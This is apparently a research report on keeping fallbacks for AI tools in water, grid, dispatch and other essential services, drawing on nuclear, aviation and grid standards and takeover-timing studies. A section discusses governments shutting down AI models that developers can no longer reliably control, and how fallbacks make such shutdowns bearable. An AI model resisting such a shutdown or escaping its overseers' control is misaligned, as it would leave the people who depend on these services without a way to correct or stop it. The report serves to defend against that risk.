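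In an old philosophical puzzle, a captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot all of them if he refuses. Jim has options, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that responsibility goes back to the captain, who created the dilemma. An operator who must choose between a suspect tool and a city without water is in a similar position. Most of the responsibility lies with whoever installed the tool without a substitute, even if nobody at the provider meant any harm.

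The argument requires that people can decide to use the substitute and that the substitute doesn't share the fault that made them want to stop the tool. The substitute doesn't have to be human, and how much of the backup should consist of people is a separate engineering question.

With these repairs, the argument supports the conclusion that control is a matter of degree. People can reasonably stop the tool on weaker evidence of a fault when the substitute is cheaper and quicker. If no substitute exists, they keep control only over faults so dangerous that losing the service would be better.

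### A button, a blindfold and a scapegoat

Even a good substitute doesn't guarantee control. Three invented cases show how the pieces can come apart.

Suppose an AI tool sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks. The night operator has a stop button and written authority to use it, but the company removed the old dosing controller when it installed the tool. One night the tool starts raising the dose for no obvious reason. Stopping it would mean sending out untreated water or none at all, so she watches the readings climb and phones her manager. An auditor would find a working button and a clear chain of command, but under the third property she has more authority than ability. A basic controller that holds a fixed safe dose would help, but a better button, more training or a firmer statement of her right to intervene would change little.

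The staff of an ambulance dispatch room have the opposite problem. They practise every month with paper cards and maps, and can take over from their AI tool within two minutes. But the tool closes calls that it classifies as duplicates, and their screens show only the final queue. One evening it starts merging separate emergencies from the same tower block. The queue looks normal, so the dispatchers have no reason to take over, and calls go unanswered even though the staff would pass any test of their fallback. They lack the information that Article 36 considered necessary for meaningful control over an attack, and the compatible picture of the situation that the second property requires. More drills won't provide either, so the dispatchers need to see some of the calls that the tool closes, or to hear from callers directly.

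In the third case, a grid operator is skilled, has time to think and can see all the available data. The AI tool recommends a switching step. A sensor has been miscalibrated since it was installed, so every display shows the step as safe. She approves it, a transformer fails, and thousands of homes lose power. The log records her approval, and the company announces that a human was in control at all times.

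In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person's blame protects the technology's reputation.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also insist that people in the system must not serve as scapegoats. Under their rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, nor authority exceed ability, the grid operator is not to blame, because nobody in her position could have detected the fault. The fourth property can be misused to blame her anyway. Investigators following a log that links each action of the AI to a human decision will reach her "yes" long before they reach the contractor who calibrated the sensor or the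 manager who cancelled the inspection. Tracing requires them to continue until they reach someone who understood the system, or should have, and could have done something about it.

Baum and colleagues would go further and hold the person who sets an agent's instructions answerable for its conduct even without fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. In the grid example, this would make the provider answerable for the blackout instead of the operator. This seems fairer, but it doesn't settle the legal question of who should pay compensation, and a provider could still try to blame the operator informally.

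Requiring that people be able to take over could make scapegoating worse, because the operator designated as the fallback is also someone to blame. Ben Green raised a similar concern about government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, by promising a human check that doesn't work, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and shift responsibility away from the agencies and companies that chose them. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, with the public able to review that case before the algorithm is used.

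Green wrote about algorithms that inform decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, so his findings don't transfer directly to a control room. The ability to take over is also easier to test than the oversight he examined. A provider can check fairly directly whether its staff can run the service without a tool by taking the tool away under safe conditions, but it is hard to check whether a judge would catch a bad risk score, because the right answer is often unknown. Green's critique still applies in full to a provider that writes "operators will assume manual control" into its plan and never tries it. It also applies to the dispatch room, where the staff's proven ability to take over could reassure managers about a tool whose errors nobody can see.

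### Interrupting a tool without shutting it down

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should make temporary, limited interventions easy, so that people have an option between leaving a tool on and stopping it. Herrmann calls a system that supports these interventions properly "intervenable". Without them, people tend to let a process run even when they are unhappy with it, because emergency stops are costly and restarting takes time.

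The emergency braking assistant in trucks is an example. It may brake unnecessarily when a car joining the motorway cuts in closely, so some drivers switch it off near junctions and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time, then turn it back on and signal that it had resumed.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they need. At the lowest level, the user pauses the process or rejects a decision. At the second, the user takes detailed control for a while, and at the third, the user temporarily changes the data, thresholds or rules that the AI uses. At higher levels, the user experiments to see how the AI reacts, adjusts how it will handle future cases, or manages several connected processes at once. To experiment, a plant operator might raise the threshold for a pump warning and check whether the AI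 would still have caught past failures.

This would help with the second premise of the refusal argument, because it makes acting on a weak suspicion less disruptive. An operator who can suspend the AI's control of one pumping station for half an hour doesn't have to choose between keeping the whole tool running and shutting it off. Frequent small interventions could also give operators some practice and help them learn where the tool goes wrong, though Herrmann is more concerned with learning about the AI than with preparing to work without it.

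Intervenability doesn't replace a fallback. In Herrmann's design, the AI stays active in the background, ready to resume, which doesn't help when its servers are down or an attacker has compromised it. Automatic resumption suits a working assistant whose user might forget about it, but a tool under suspicion should stay off until a person decides otherwise. Herrmann also allows for a configuration in which the system ends an intervention that could lead to danger. This may save lives in a car, but in a waterworks whose tool has faulty sensors, it would return control to the tool that needs correcting.

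The evidence for intervenability is thin. Herrmann derived the six levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, without running experiments, and acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface. He also offers no study to support the claim that people avoid emergency stops. The claim fits the arithmetic above, and most people who have worked with machinery would probably find it plausible, but it is still unclear how strongly operators hesitate and how much a less disruptive option would change that.

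### Switching off AI across a society

The refusal argument also applies at a much larger scale. Suppose a government learns that a widely used AI model has a dangerous flaw, or that its developers can no longer reliably control it, and considers ordering every copy to shut down. If hospitals, grids and food distributors all depend on the model, the order would harm all of them at once. If that harm is great enough, officials will wait for stronger evidence, like the operator at the waterworks, and waiting may be far more dangerous. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Gruetzemacher expects decision-makers to authorise emergency shutdowns more readily if they know that the resulting harm will be manageable. A fallback in each essential service would be one way to limit that harm.

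Ordinary preparation for outages also helps with AI safety. A water company that keeps a simple controller and people who can use it is mainly protecting its own customers, but it also makes a general shutdown of AI systems slightly less disruptive. No single company has much reason to take that second benefit into account.

Two recent papers suggest that the connection is even closer, because they locate control in human institutions instead of in the relationship between a person and a machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Its example of lacking control is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so goes hungry. Whoever is in control, whether an individual or a group, must be able to set and revise goals. They also need a working loop of sensing,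 deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts whose goals are compatible with those of the whole.

On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A society that shuts down a dangerous model and then cannot supply drinking water has ended the model's influence, but it hasn't regained control over its water. The fallback is therefore part of control, as well as a way to make a shutdown bearable. This argument for the principle doesn't depend on the refusal argument. But the definition is very broad. A drought or a strike can also stop people from reliably achieving their goals, and someone worried about AI systems that resist correction might reasonably want a separate word for that problem.

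Sienicki and Sienicki keep intervention central, but they treat the capacity to intervene as a property of the wider system of people, organisations and equipment. It depends on whether people can observe and locate the dangerous process, whether someone has effective authority, whether they can isolate the relevant parts, how heavily important functions depend on the AI, and whether independent fallbacks exist. They write this as a mathematical function but don't specify its form, so it serves only as a checklist. The checklist shows that a fallback deals with only some of the obstacles to a shutdown. If officials don't detect the problem, or the model is running in countries that ignore the order, well-prepared waterworks won't help them shut it down. The paper also connects dependence with gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as people delegate more to AI.

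A general shutdown also strains fallbacks more than the failure of one provider's tool does, because neighbouring services that would normally lend staff or take in patients lose their own tools at the same time. The services also depend on each other. For example, a waterworks with an excellent manual procedure still needs electricity for its pumps. The harm from a general shutdown therefore depends heavily on the least prepared of the services that others rely on.

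Governments could switch off some AI systems and leave others running. An order aimed at one family of general-purpose models could exclude a small optimiser that a water company trained for its own pumps and runs on its own computers. To issue such an order with any confidence, officials would need to know beforehand which essential services use the affected models, including indirectly through a supplier's software.

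## How do safety-critical industries divide the backup between people and machines?

The aviation, nuclear power, electricity and chemical industries usually give the fast, predictable part of a backup to a machine, preferably a simple one. People get the slower part, including judging whether to trust the main system, switching to an alternative, and handling problems the designers didn't foresee. These industries settled on this division before they had AI tools, and some of their reasons for it apply to AI better than others.

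### Five ways to design for failure

Engineers have five standard ideas for keeping a fault from turning into a disaster:

- Redundancy means having more of something than normal operation needs. A waterworks installs three pumps where two can meet the demand.
- Diversity means having a second method that works differently. US General Design Criterion 26 requires a reactor to have two independent systems, of different design principles, for controlling the nuclear reaction. One uses control rods, and in many reactors the other adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water.
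- Defence in depth is a series of layers that must all fail before anyone gets hurt. A chemical tank might have a level controller, an alarm that calls an operator, an automatic cut-off valve and a wall to hold any spill.
- A fail-safe design ends up in a harmless state when it breaks. Electromagnets hold up the control rods in many reactors, so a power cut drops the rods into the core and stops the reaction.
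- A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault. An airliner that lands itself in thick fog has enough autopilot channels to finish the landing if one fails in the last few seconds.

Fail-safe design is usually cheaper, but it only helps where a harmless state exists. A power grid or an intensive care ward has no such state, so it needs something closer to fail-operational design.

### Two copies of the same mistake

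Redundancy works well against wear, because two pumps seldom break down in the same hour by chance. But software fails when it receives an input its designers handled wrongly, and every copy handles that input the same way, so a backup copy fails too.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical units for measuring its motion, one in use and one on standby. Both ran software from the older Ariane 4. Because the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, a number grew too large for the space the program allotted to it, and the standby unit shut down. The unit in use shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket swerved and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. Its designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a second unit would have helped against.

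A shared cause can make two units much more likely to fail together. Suppose that each unit fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million times. Engineers often account for shared causes with β, the fraction of one unit's failures that also disable the other. The probability that both fail together is then roughly β × 1/1,000. If β is 10 per cent, that is once in 10,000 times, or a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent. A third identical unit barely helps, because the shared faults disable it too. For a software defect, β is close to 100 per cent, so a second copy of the same software adds almost no protection.

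A second copy of an alarm tool on a local server does not protect against the tool's own errors. Two copies of a language model may word their answers differently, because these models usually choose words with some randomness, but they share the same training and tend to have the same blind spots.

US nuclear regulators have worked on this problem since 1969, when they asked reactor manufacturers to look for shared failures in their designs. According to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) guidance for reviewers of digital control systems, redundant systems may be open to common-cause failure if they have identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, or unidentified dependencies, such as a shared network or power supply. Testing offers limited protection, because all but fairly simple digital systems are too complex to test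 fully. A large neural network is surely too complex as well.

NRC also distinguishes two effects of such a failure. The system may not act when it should, or it may act when no action is needed. A backup that starts only when an AI tool stops responding would miss the second effect, such as a tool opening the wrong breakers. Providers planning for an AI outage tend to think of the first.

Writing the software twice gives limited protection, because both versions can fail on the same input. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input over a thousand times, far more often than if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different people got them wrong. AI models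 show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

Diversity is also a matter of degree, and it is hard to tell how much is enough. Mays, Muhlheim and colleagues studied practice in nuclear and other industries for the NRC and included a method for scoring diversity. The NRC tells its reviewers not to rely on the score alone, because nobody has benchmarked the method. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reported that regulators in different countries all recognise the need for diversity but accept different ways of demonstrating it. It also reported that an NRC study of guidance from NASA, the US aviation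 regulator and the chemical industry's safety centre found their methods mostly comparable to the nuclear ones.

### What people do in aircraft, reactors, grids and chemical plants

In a Boeing 737, hydraulic power normally moves the main control surfaces. If both main hydraulic systems fail, the pilots can still move the ailerons and elevators through cables, although the controls become much heavier. This is manual reversion in the literal sense, because the pilots supply the physical force as well as the judgement. The backup still relies partly on a machine, because the rudder has a standby hydraulic supply.

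The Airbus A320 has computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Its designers used two main kinds of flight-control computer, with different hardware and software, so that a defect in one kind would leave the other working. If all the computers stop, the pilots can keep the aircraft roughly under control with the rudder pedals and a mechanical wheel that trims the tail. This gives them time to restore a computer, but Airbus didn't intend it for completing a normal flight.

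On the Space Shuttle, people had an even narrower role. Four of its computers ran the same flight software, and a fifth ran a backup program that a different company had written. The crew could not fly the shuttle without a computer, but they could press a button to give control to the fifth computer, though no crew ever had to.

Nuclear reactors have automatic systems that detect dangerous conditions and stop the chain reaction. If a common-cause failure could disable those systems and the risk is significant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a diverse backup. The backup can be automatic, or it can be manual if operators have enough time to act. It can perform a different function from the system it replaces, and it doesn't have to meet the strictest equipment standards as long as it is good enough to work reliably.

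The control room also needs displays and controls that are independent of the new digital system, so that operators can start the most important safety functions themselves, such as stopping the reaction, removing heat from the core and sealing the containment building. Operators can start a whole system with one action instead of positioning each valve. In case the control room itself is lost, for example in a fire, General Design Criterion 19 requires equipment elsewhere in the plant that can promptly shut the reactor down and keep it safe while hot. This equipment must also be potentially capable of cooling the reactor down later, using suitable procedures.

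Even the nuclear industry adjusts its demands to the risk. The shutdown system gets a more rigorous analysis than the chiller that cools the control room, because operators have other ways to deal with a hot room and can shut the reactor down if necessary. In 2023 the Commission allowed applicants to use risk analysis to argue that a particular shared failure is too insignificant to need a diverse backup. Applicants can also propose an alternative to the independent controls if their design is equally safe.

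On a power grid, relays disconnect faulty lines, and automatic controls at the power stations hold the frequency steady. People plan, reconfigure and rebuild the network. The North American reliability standard EOP-005 requires transmission operators to have a plan for restoring the grid after a blackout, using black-start power stations, which can start without outside electricity. Operators energise the lines in stages, reconnect customers in blocks that the available generators can support, and join the separately powered sections of the grid. The power stations' own controls keep regulating speed and voltage throughout.

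A companion standard, EOP-008, covers the loss of a control centre. Operators must have backup functionality that doesn't depend on the primary centre, and must be able to get it fully working within two hours. This deals well with a fire or a flood. But if both centres run the same control software or the same AI tool, the same fault could affect both.

Chemical plants usually separate the control system, which keeps the process near its targets, from a safety system that shuts the process down. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and has a narrow job, such as closing the feed when the pressure passes a set limit. If it also fails, a mechanical relief valve can open. Plants don't rely on operators to react quickly enough to prevent an explosion, but operators respond to alarms before the process reaches the limit, can press an emergency stop, and later decide whether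 to restart.

The backup generally does less than the main system, and its simplicity lets engineers test it much more thoroughly. None of these industries requires people to do by hand everything that the automation did.

### When people are too slow or too few

When lightning strikes a transmission line, relays and breakers typically disconnect it in about a tenth of a second, faster than any operator could. Overloads develop more slowly, so people and relays share the work. An overloaded line heats up and expands, and after some time the relays disconnect it automatically. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe the "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If the relays will disconnect a line in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, the operator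 has eight minutes to choose. If the operator takes longer, the line will disconnect before the power station has finished responding, and the operator will have to manage the consequences.

Some aircraft are too unstable for a pilot to fly without computers. The computers on NASA's experimental X-29 had to correct its flight up to 40 times a second. Cables to the control surfaces would have been useless to the pilot, so the engineers backed up the three digital computers with three analogue ones.

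In other cases people are fast enough, but there are too few of them. Mussi and colleagues point out that decisions get more complex as a network gains power lines, trains or flights. A team that could reschedule a small railway by hand may be unable to reschedule a large one, even with plenty of time for each decision.

A provider that can't use people as the immediate backup has roughly four substitutes. The most obvious is simpler automation, such as a controller that holds a fixed chlorine dose or a rule that disconnects some customers when the grid's frequency falls too low. It is less efficient than the AI tool, but that is usually acceptable for a day. However, the AI tool may have put the service in a state that the simpler system can't manage. For example, if an optimiser runs trains closer together than any timetable planner would, the old signalling rules have to manage a very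 crowded railway when it fails. Where this could happen, the provider has to limit the AI tool during normal operation to conditions that the backup can handle.

A different AI model can preserve more of the tool's performance. It works well as a backup when the first model's supplier has an outage, because staff need no new skills to use it. For the reasons Kim and colleagues found, it is less useful when the first model has made a mistake. The two models may also run in the same data centre.

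More essential services can stop safely than it might seem, as long as the stop is local. A water company can stop one pumping station for several hours if a reservoir supplies the customers meanwhile, but the stop is no longer safe once the reservoir runs low.

Slowing operations reduces the workload to what people can handle. In air traffic control, supervisors split or merge sectors of airspace depending on traffic and available staff, and they can restrict how many aircraft enter. According to Mussi and colleagues, supervisors currently manage sectors without an integrated tool, so if an AI system took over this task, they would at first still be able to do it themselves. Slowing down has less effect on demand that has already arrived, because aircraft in the air still have to land and an emergency department can't postpone treating heart attacks.

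### People or a second machine?

For slower tasks, a provider may have a real choice between people and another machine. It would be natural to choose whichever makes fewer mistakes. However, the backup only matters once the tool has failed, so what counts is how often the backup fails in those particular cases:

P(both fail) = P(tool fails) × P(backup fails, given that the tool has failed)

In the invented figures below, the tool fails in one situation in 1,000.

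| Backup | Fails overall | Fails when the tool has failed | Both fail, per 10,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the tool | 0.1% | 100% | 10 |
| Different AI model | 0.2% | 60% | 6 |
| People | 10% | 20% | 2 |

The people in this table are a better backup than the different model, even though they make fifty times as many mistakes, because they mostly make them in cases the tool gets right. The different model would be the better backup if it failed in fewer than 20 per cent of the cases where the tool fails. A provider can't look this percentage up and may not have had enough failures to estimate it well, so in practice it has to judge how much the backup has in common with the tool.

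People are less independent of the tool than they appear, because an operator may rely on the same measurements as the tool after they have stopped updating, or may have spent the whole shift agreeing with the tool.

People also have authority. Someone has to decide which district loses power, and should have to answer for that decision. Sharma and Pursiainen assign large crises to their "human-in-command" mode, where people set the goals and limits, because the trade-offs need political, legal and ethical accountability. This is a good reason to put a person in charge of the backup, but not to have people do the work by hand. The shuttle's crew, for example, would have had full authority over a backup that was entirely software.

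Sharma and Pursiainen argue for relying on people mainly because of events that nobody has modelled. When AI has no adequate rules for the conditions it faces, they argue, it may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People can interpret the context, reframe the problem and improvise from past experience. The paper leaves more predictable work to the modes with less human involvement, and a provider may have to switch between modes or run several at once. The paper is conceptual and draws on crisis research but has no experiments, so it gives reasons to expect a human advantage without measuring its size.

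In 1989, an engine on a DC-10 airliner broke apart over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems, a common-cause failure that the designers had thought practically impossible. The plane had no manual way to move its control surfaces, and the crew had no procedure for losing all three systems. Helped by an instructor who happened to be a passenger, they steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

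But improvisation often fails. Four years before Sioux City, a Japan Airlines crew also lost all hydraulic control, tried for about half an hour to steer with the engines, and crashed, killing 520 people. The Sioux City landing is famous partly because it was so unlikely to work. Once someone has anticipated an unusual failure, a machine can often handle it better than people can. In 1995, NASA landed an MD-11, a later relative of the DC-10, using software that steered by engine thrust alone.

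Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information increase misjudgements, narrow people's attention and make them less able to tolerate complexity. People also get tired, and a tool can fail in the middle of the night. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that neither people nor AI is enough alone in a crisis.

Human takeover can be much more dangerous than leaving the automation in control, as it was at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators wrongly believed that the system held too much water and cut the flow back, and about half of the core melted.

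Reactor designers partly guard against operators wrongly overriding automatic protection by making protective actions easier to start than to stop. Operators can start one at any time, but once started, it normally runs to completion before they reset it. This works because protective actions move a reactor toward a safe state. On a grid, opening a breaker may protect a line or black out a hospital, so the provider can't make one choice easy and the other hard. It has to show operators clearly what the tool is doing and give them a way to check it. Otherwise they will sometimes take over from a tool that was right.

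#### Does better AI weaken the case for people?

Better AI weakens part of this argument. Sharma and Pursiainen's claim about novelty fits a model trained on the records of past storms to rank alarms, but it fits a general-purpose model less well. A general-purpose model can read an equipment manual it has never encountered, reason about an unfamiliar fault and draft a plan. Its training data may also include a rare failure that happened once in another country and would be new to everyone in the control room. It would be a mistake to design a fallback on the assumption that AI is helpless whenever something new happens, and that assumption will become less accurate as models improve.

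Improvements in AI have much less effect on the case for independence. People are needed when the AI has failed, and a more capable tool fails mostly on the cases that are hardest for AI, which a second model of similar ability could well get wrong too. Better reasoning also doesn't help a tool whose data centre has lost power, or that officials have ordered everybody to switch off. So the argument for people should rest less on superior judgement than it did ten years ago, and more on the fact that they don't depend on the same servers as the AI.

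This suggests combining them. A simple controller can maintain the minimum service level while people find out what went wrong. A second AI model might help by suggesting explanations, and if it has no control over the equipment, a wrong explanation would only lose people a little time.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

International standards bodies have started to adapt these ideas. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report on protective functions that keep equipment in a safe state, like the chemical plant's automatic cut-off. It covers AI used inside such a function, AI used to design one, and conventional protection for equipment that AI controls. The last of these carries over most directly, because the chemical plant's shutdown system works the same way whether a person, a simple controller or a neural network set the temperature. The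 report also covers redundancy, diversity, supervision that keeps an AI component's behaviour within limits, and mechanisms for switching away from the component.

The report grades AI by its effect on the safety function, from level A1, where AI can make automated decisions inside a safety-relevant system, to level D, where AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. An optimiser that runs a chemical column closer to its pressure limit could trigger the shutdown system more often. The shutdown system would still be independent, but its rare failures would matter more.

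The usual way of proving that software is safe works poorly for machine learning. Engineers normally write a specification and check the program against it, but a machine-learning model gets most of its behaviour from data. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns that a model will be wrong if its training data leave out important cases, and that further training can overemphasise common conditions over rare but critical ones. If the model keeps learning in use, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Mature functional safety standards don't yet deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

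ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines an AI system as controllable if it can show its state to a controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. It leaves open whether the controller is an authorised person or another machine. It treats handing over control as a process that takes time and other resources and may involve uncertainty on both sides. It also counts any uncertain state as unsafe, which is a sensible rule for a control room where nobody is sure whether the tool is working.

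Deep learning is again a problem, because designers can't list all of a model's possible outputs in advance and some of its states may remain unidentified. A handover procedure that depends on recognising the tool's state will therefore sometimes fail to cover the state the tool is in. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude from the two documents that higher autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

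Both documents leave a gap for essential services. Functional safety aims to put the equipment into a safe state, but in many essential services the equipment has no safe state. The controllability specification notes that a system can be in a safe state while failing to do its job, as when a lending tool wrongly blocks a loan. For a tool that dispatches ambulances, that failure is itself the danger. The two conditions for controllability also assume that the AI system is running. A tool whose server has burned down can't show its state or accept instructions, and that is when the provider needs the fallback.

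DIN's *Functional safety and AI systems*, a project page from the German standards body, describes the first part of the successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as providing requirements, whereas the 2024 report gave only information. BSI, the British standards body, lists guidance on how security threats affect safety and says the scope has not changed. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* volume of worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Because the scope is unchanged, the new series will probably help a provider build a reliable switch from the AI tool to its backup, but leave the provider to work out whether the people who take over can keep the service going.

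## How much time and staff does a takeover need?

A takeover needs enough time for the slowest crew that might be on duty, and enough people to do at least the urgent work as fast as it arrives. A provider can estimate both before anything fails. The nuclear industry has detailed methods for estimating the time, and much of the staffing can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### From the first sign to a working service

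Suppose an AI tool at a waterworks starts adding too little chlorine, and the water takes 60 minutes to reach the first customers. Somebody has to do five things within that hour. The times here are invented.

| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The operator notices that the chlorine reading is falling | 12 |
| Diagnosing | She rules out a bad sensor and finds that the tool is at fault | 15 |
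| Deciding | She picks a fixed dose and gets her supervisor's agreement | 5 |
| Acting | A colleague walks to the dosing room and sets the pump by hand | 10 |
| Confirming | They wait for a sample that shows the dose is right | 8 |

The takeover requires 50 minutes. Its time margin, which is the time available minus the time required, is 60 − 50 = 10 minutes.

Setting the pump takes only a fifth of the total time. Halving the time it takes to reach and adjust the pump would add five minutes to the margin, while an alarm that cut detection from 12 minutes to two would add ten. If a drill starts with an instructor announcing that the tool has failed, it skips the first two steps, which in this case make up more than half of the work.

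The available time also depends on when counting starts. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, 2007 guidance on fires in nuclear plants, measures it from the first cue that an action is needed. An AI tool can give bad output for a long time before anyone gets a cue, so a provider should count from the failure itself.

### When nuclear engineers count on a person

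Nuclear engineers "credit" a manual action when they assume in a plant's safety case that operators will do it in time. They have argued for decades about what should justify that assumption.

An early answer was the table of minimum times in ANSI/ANS-58.8, a standard that the American Nuclear Society (ANS) first published in 1984. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, an earlier edition set the minimum intervals that a plant's design had to allow before engineers could count on an operator's action. It did not set staffing levels or predict how long operators would actually take. The standard also let engineers rely on operators only if a single wrong manipulation would not violate the plant's design requirements, a rule quoted in NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997).

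Fixed intervals are easy to apply but hard to verify. In 1995, NRC staff proposed endorsing the standard to settle an open safety question. According to the NRC, their advisory committee opposed this because the technical basis for the standard was not available for review. The intervals are also dated, since engineers validated them on analogue controls. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), describes its scope as criteria and methods for calculating, validating and tracking time requirements.

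#### Possible once is not good enough

Under the 2007 fire guidance, an action that a crew completes in time in one attempt out of three is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions.

To show that an action is feasible, a plant has a randomly chosen crew carry it out as realistically as possible. The crew has to diagnose the problem, collect equipment, travel to the right place, do the work and check that it worked. But a demonstration is usually easier than a real fire. It may leave out smoke, noise, a locked door, a stiff valve wheel, or a colleague who is at the far end of the site. The plant therefore has to show that there is extra time for whatever the demonstration left out.

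NRC found no data it could use directly to decide how much time to allow beyond what a crew needs in a demonstration, so in 2004 it asked a panel of experts. Their answers suggested doubling the demonstrated time. If a crew takes 15 minutes in the demonstration, the plant should be able to go 30 minutes without the crew's action and not be damaged. NRC published this as an illustration and said that analysts need not always use a factor of two. That seems right, since the number came from judgement about fires in nuclear plants. Still, doubling drill times seems reasonable for a water company that has nothing better to use.

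#### Every crew has to pass

NRC later wrote more general guidance, partly because digital protection systems could fail from a common cause. It published this guidance in 2014 as Appendix 18-A of its *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*. NRC had revised the draft after commenters asked for more help with uncertainty in both the time available and the time required. NRC (2016) replaced the appendix with an attachment that covers manual actions in general.

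Under this guidance, the plant first calculates the time available from the physics of the event. It then estimates the time required by splitting the job into small tasks, such as acknowledging an alarm or starting a pump. The estimate may assume only the alarms and controls that would still work. One acceptable margin between the two times is the longest it would take to recover from any single credible mistake. If the difference is less than 30 minutes, reviewers look more closely, and the plant should check its estimate by at least two methods. The people who check the estimate should not be the ones who made it.

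Then the crews try the action in real time on a full simulator of the plant. At an existing plant, every crew takes part. Their mean time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available.

Suppose a plant has 30 minutes for an action, estimates that it takes 20 and adds an eight-minute margin for a mistake. Four crews take 14, 16, 18 and 24 minutes. The slowest crew needs 32 minutes with the margin, so the plant cannot credit the action, even though the mean of 18 minutes would pass. The plant has to change the design or the procedure, and if that doesn't work, NRC tells it to consider automation. A provider that reported only the mean would miss this problem, which matters because customers can't choose which crew is on duty when the tool fails.

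The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shows how a calculation can go wrong without such a test. If a tank of emergency cooling water ran low after a leak, operators would have to take more than ten manual actions to help switch the pumps to another source. In 1996 the plant changed its procedure, which left them less time, and assumed 11.3 minutes for a small leak. NRC inspectors found that the plant had too little evidence for the worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. The simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews had never been timed on it. The analysis also left out plausible operator errors. An AI drill has the same weakness if the training system can simulate a tool that is switched off but can't simulate one that gives wrong output.

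A successful test also goes out of date. The NRC wants plants to keep monitoring whether operators can still perform credited actions, but it doesn't require plants to repeat the full validation periodically. The fire guidance calls for repeated demonstrations of the more complicated actions.

These methods transfer well to a task with a physical deadline, like the chlorine dose, but less well to ambulance dispatch, where the time available depends on who calls. Nuclear operators also have detailed procedures and expensive simulators to help them. Many credited actions are finished once the reactor is in a safe state, whereas a dispatcher who takes over from an AI tool has to keep doing its work until somebody repairs it.

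### Ten seconds at the wheel

Researchers have timed many more takeovers in cars than in control rooms. UN Regulation 157, which entered into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020), covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorway-type roads. When the driver must take over, the car issues a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before beginning a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop.

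The regulation helps with the early steps of a takeover. According to the first amendment from UNECE, the UN commission that administers these rules, the car must suspend any built-in display the driver was using for something other than driving. Later amendments raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h, at which a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Above 60 km/h, UNECE requires the car to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it doesn't have to stop in fast traffic.

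Ten seconds is well above the usual measured takeover time, which is roughly the time from the request until the driver brakes, steers or otherwise takes control. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of takeover time. The study averages had a mean of about 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, and ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet, and less time when the situation was urgent. Where the average was longer, individual drivers also varied more, so the slowest drivers were slower than the average alone suggests.

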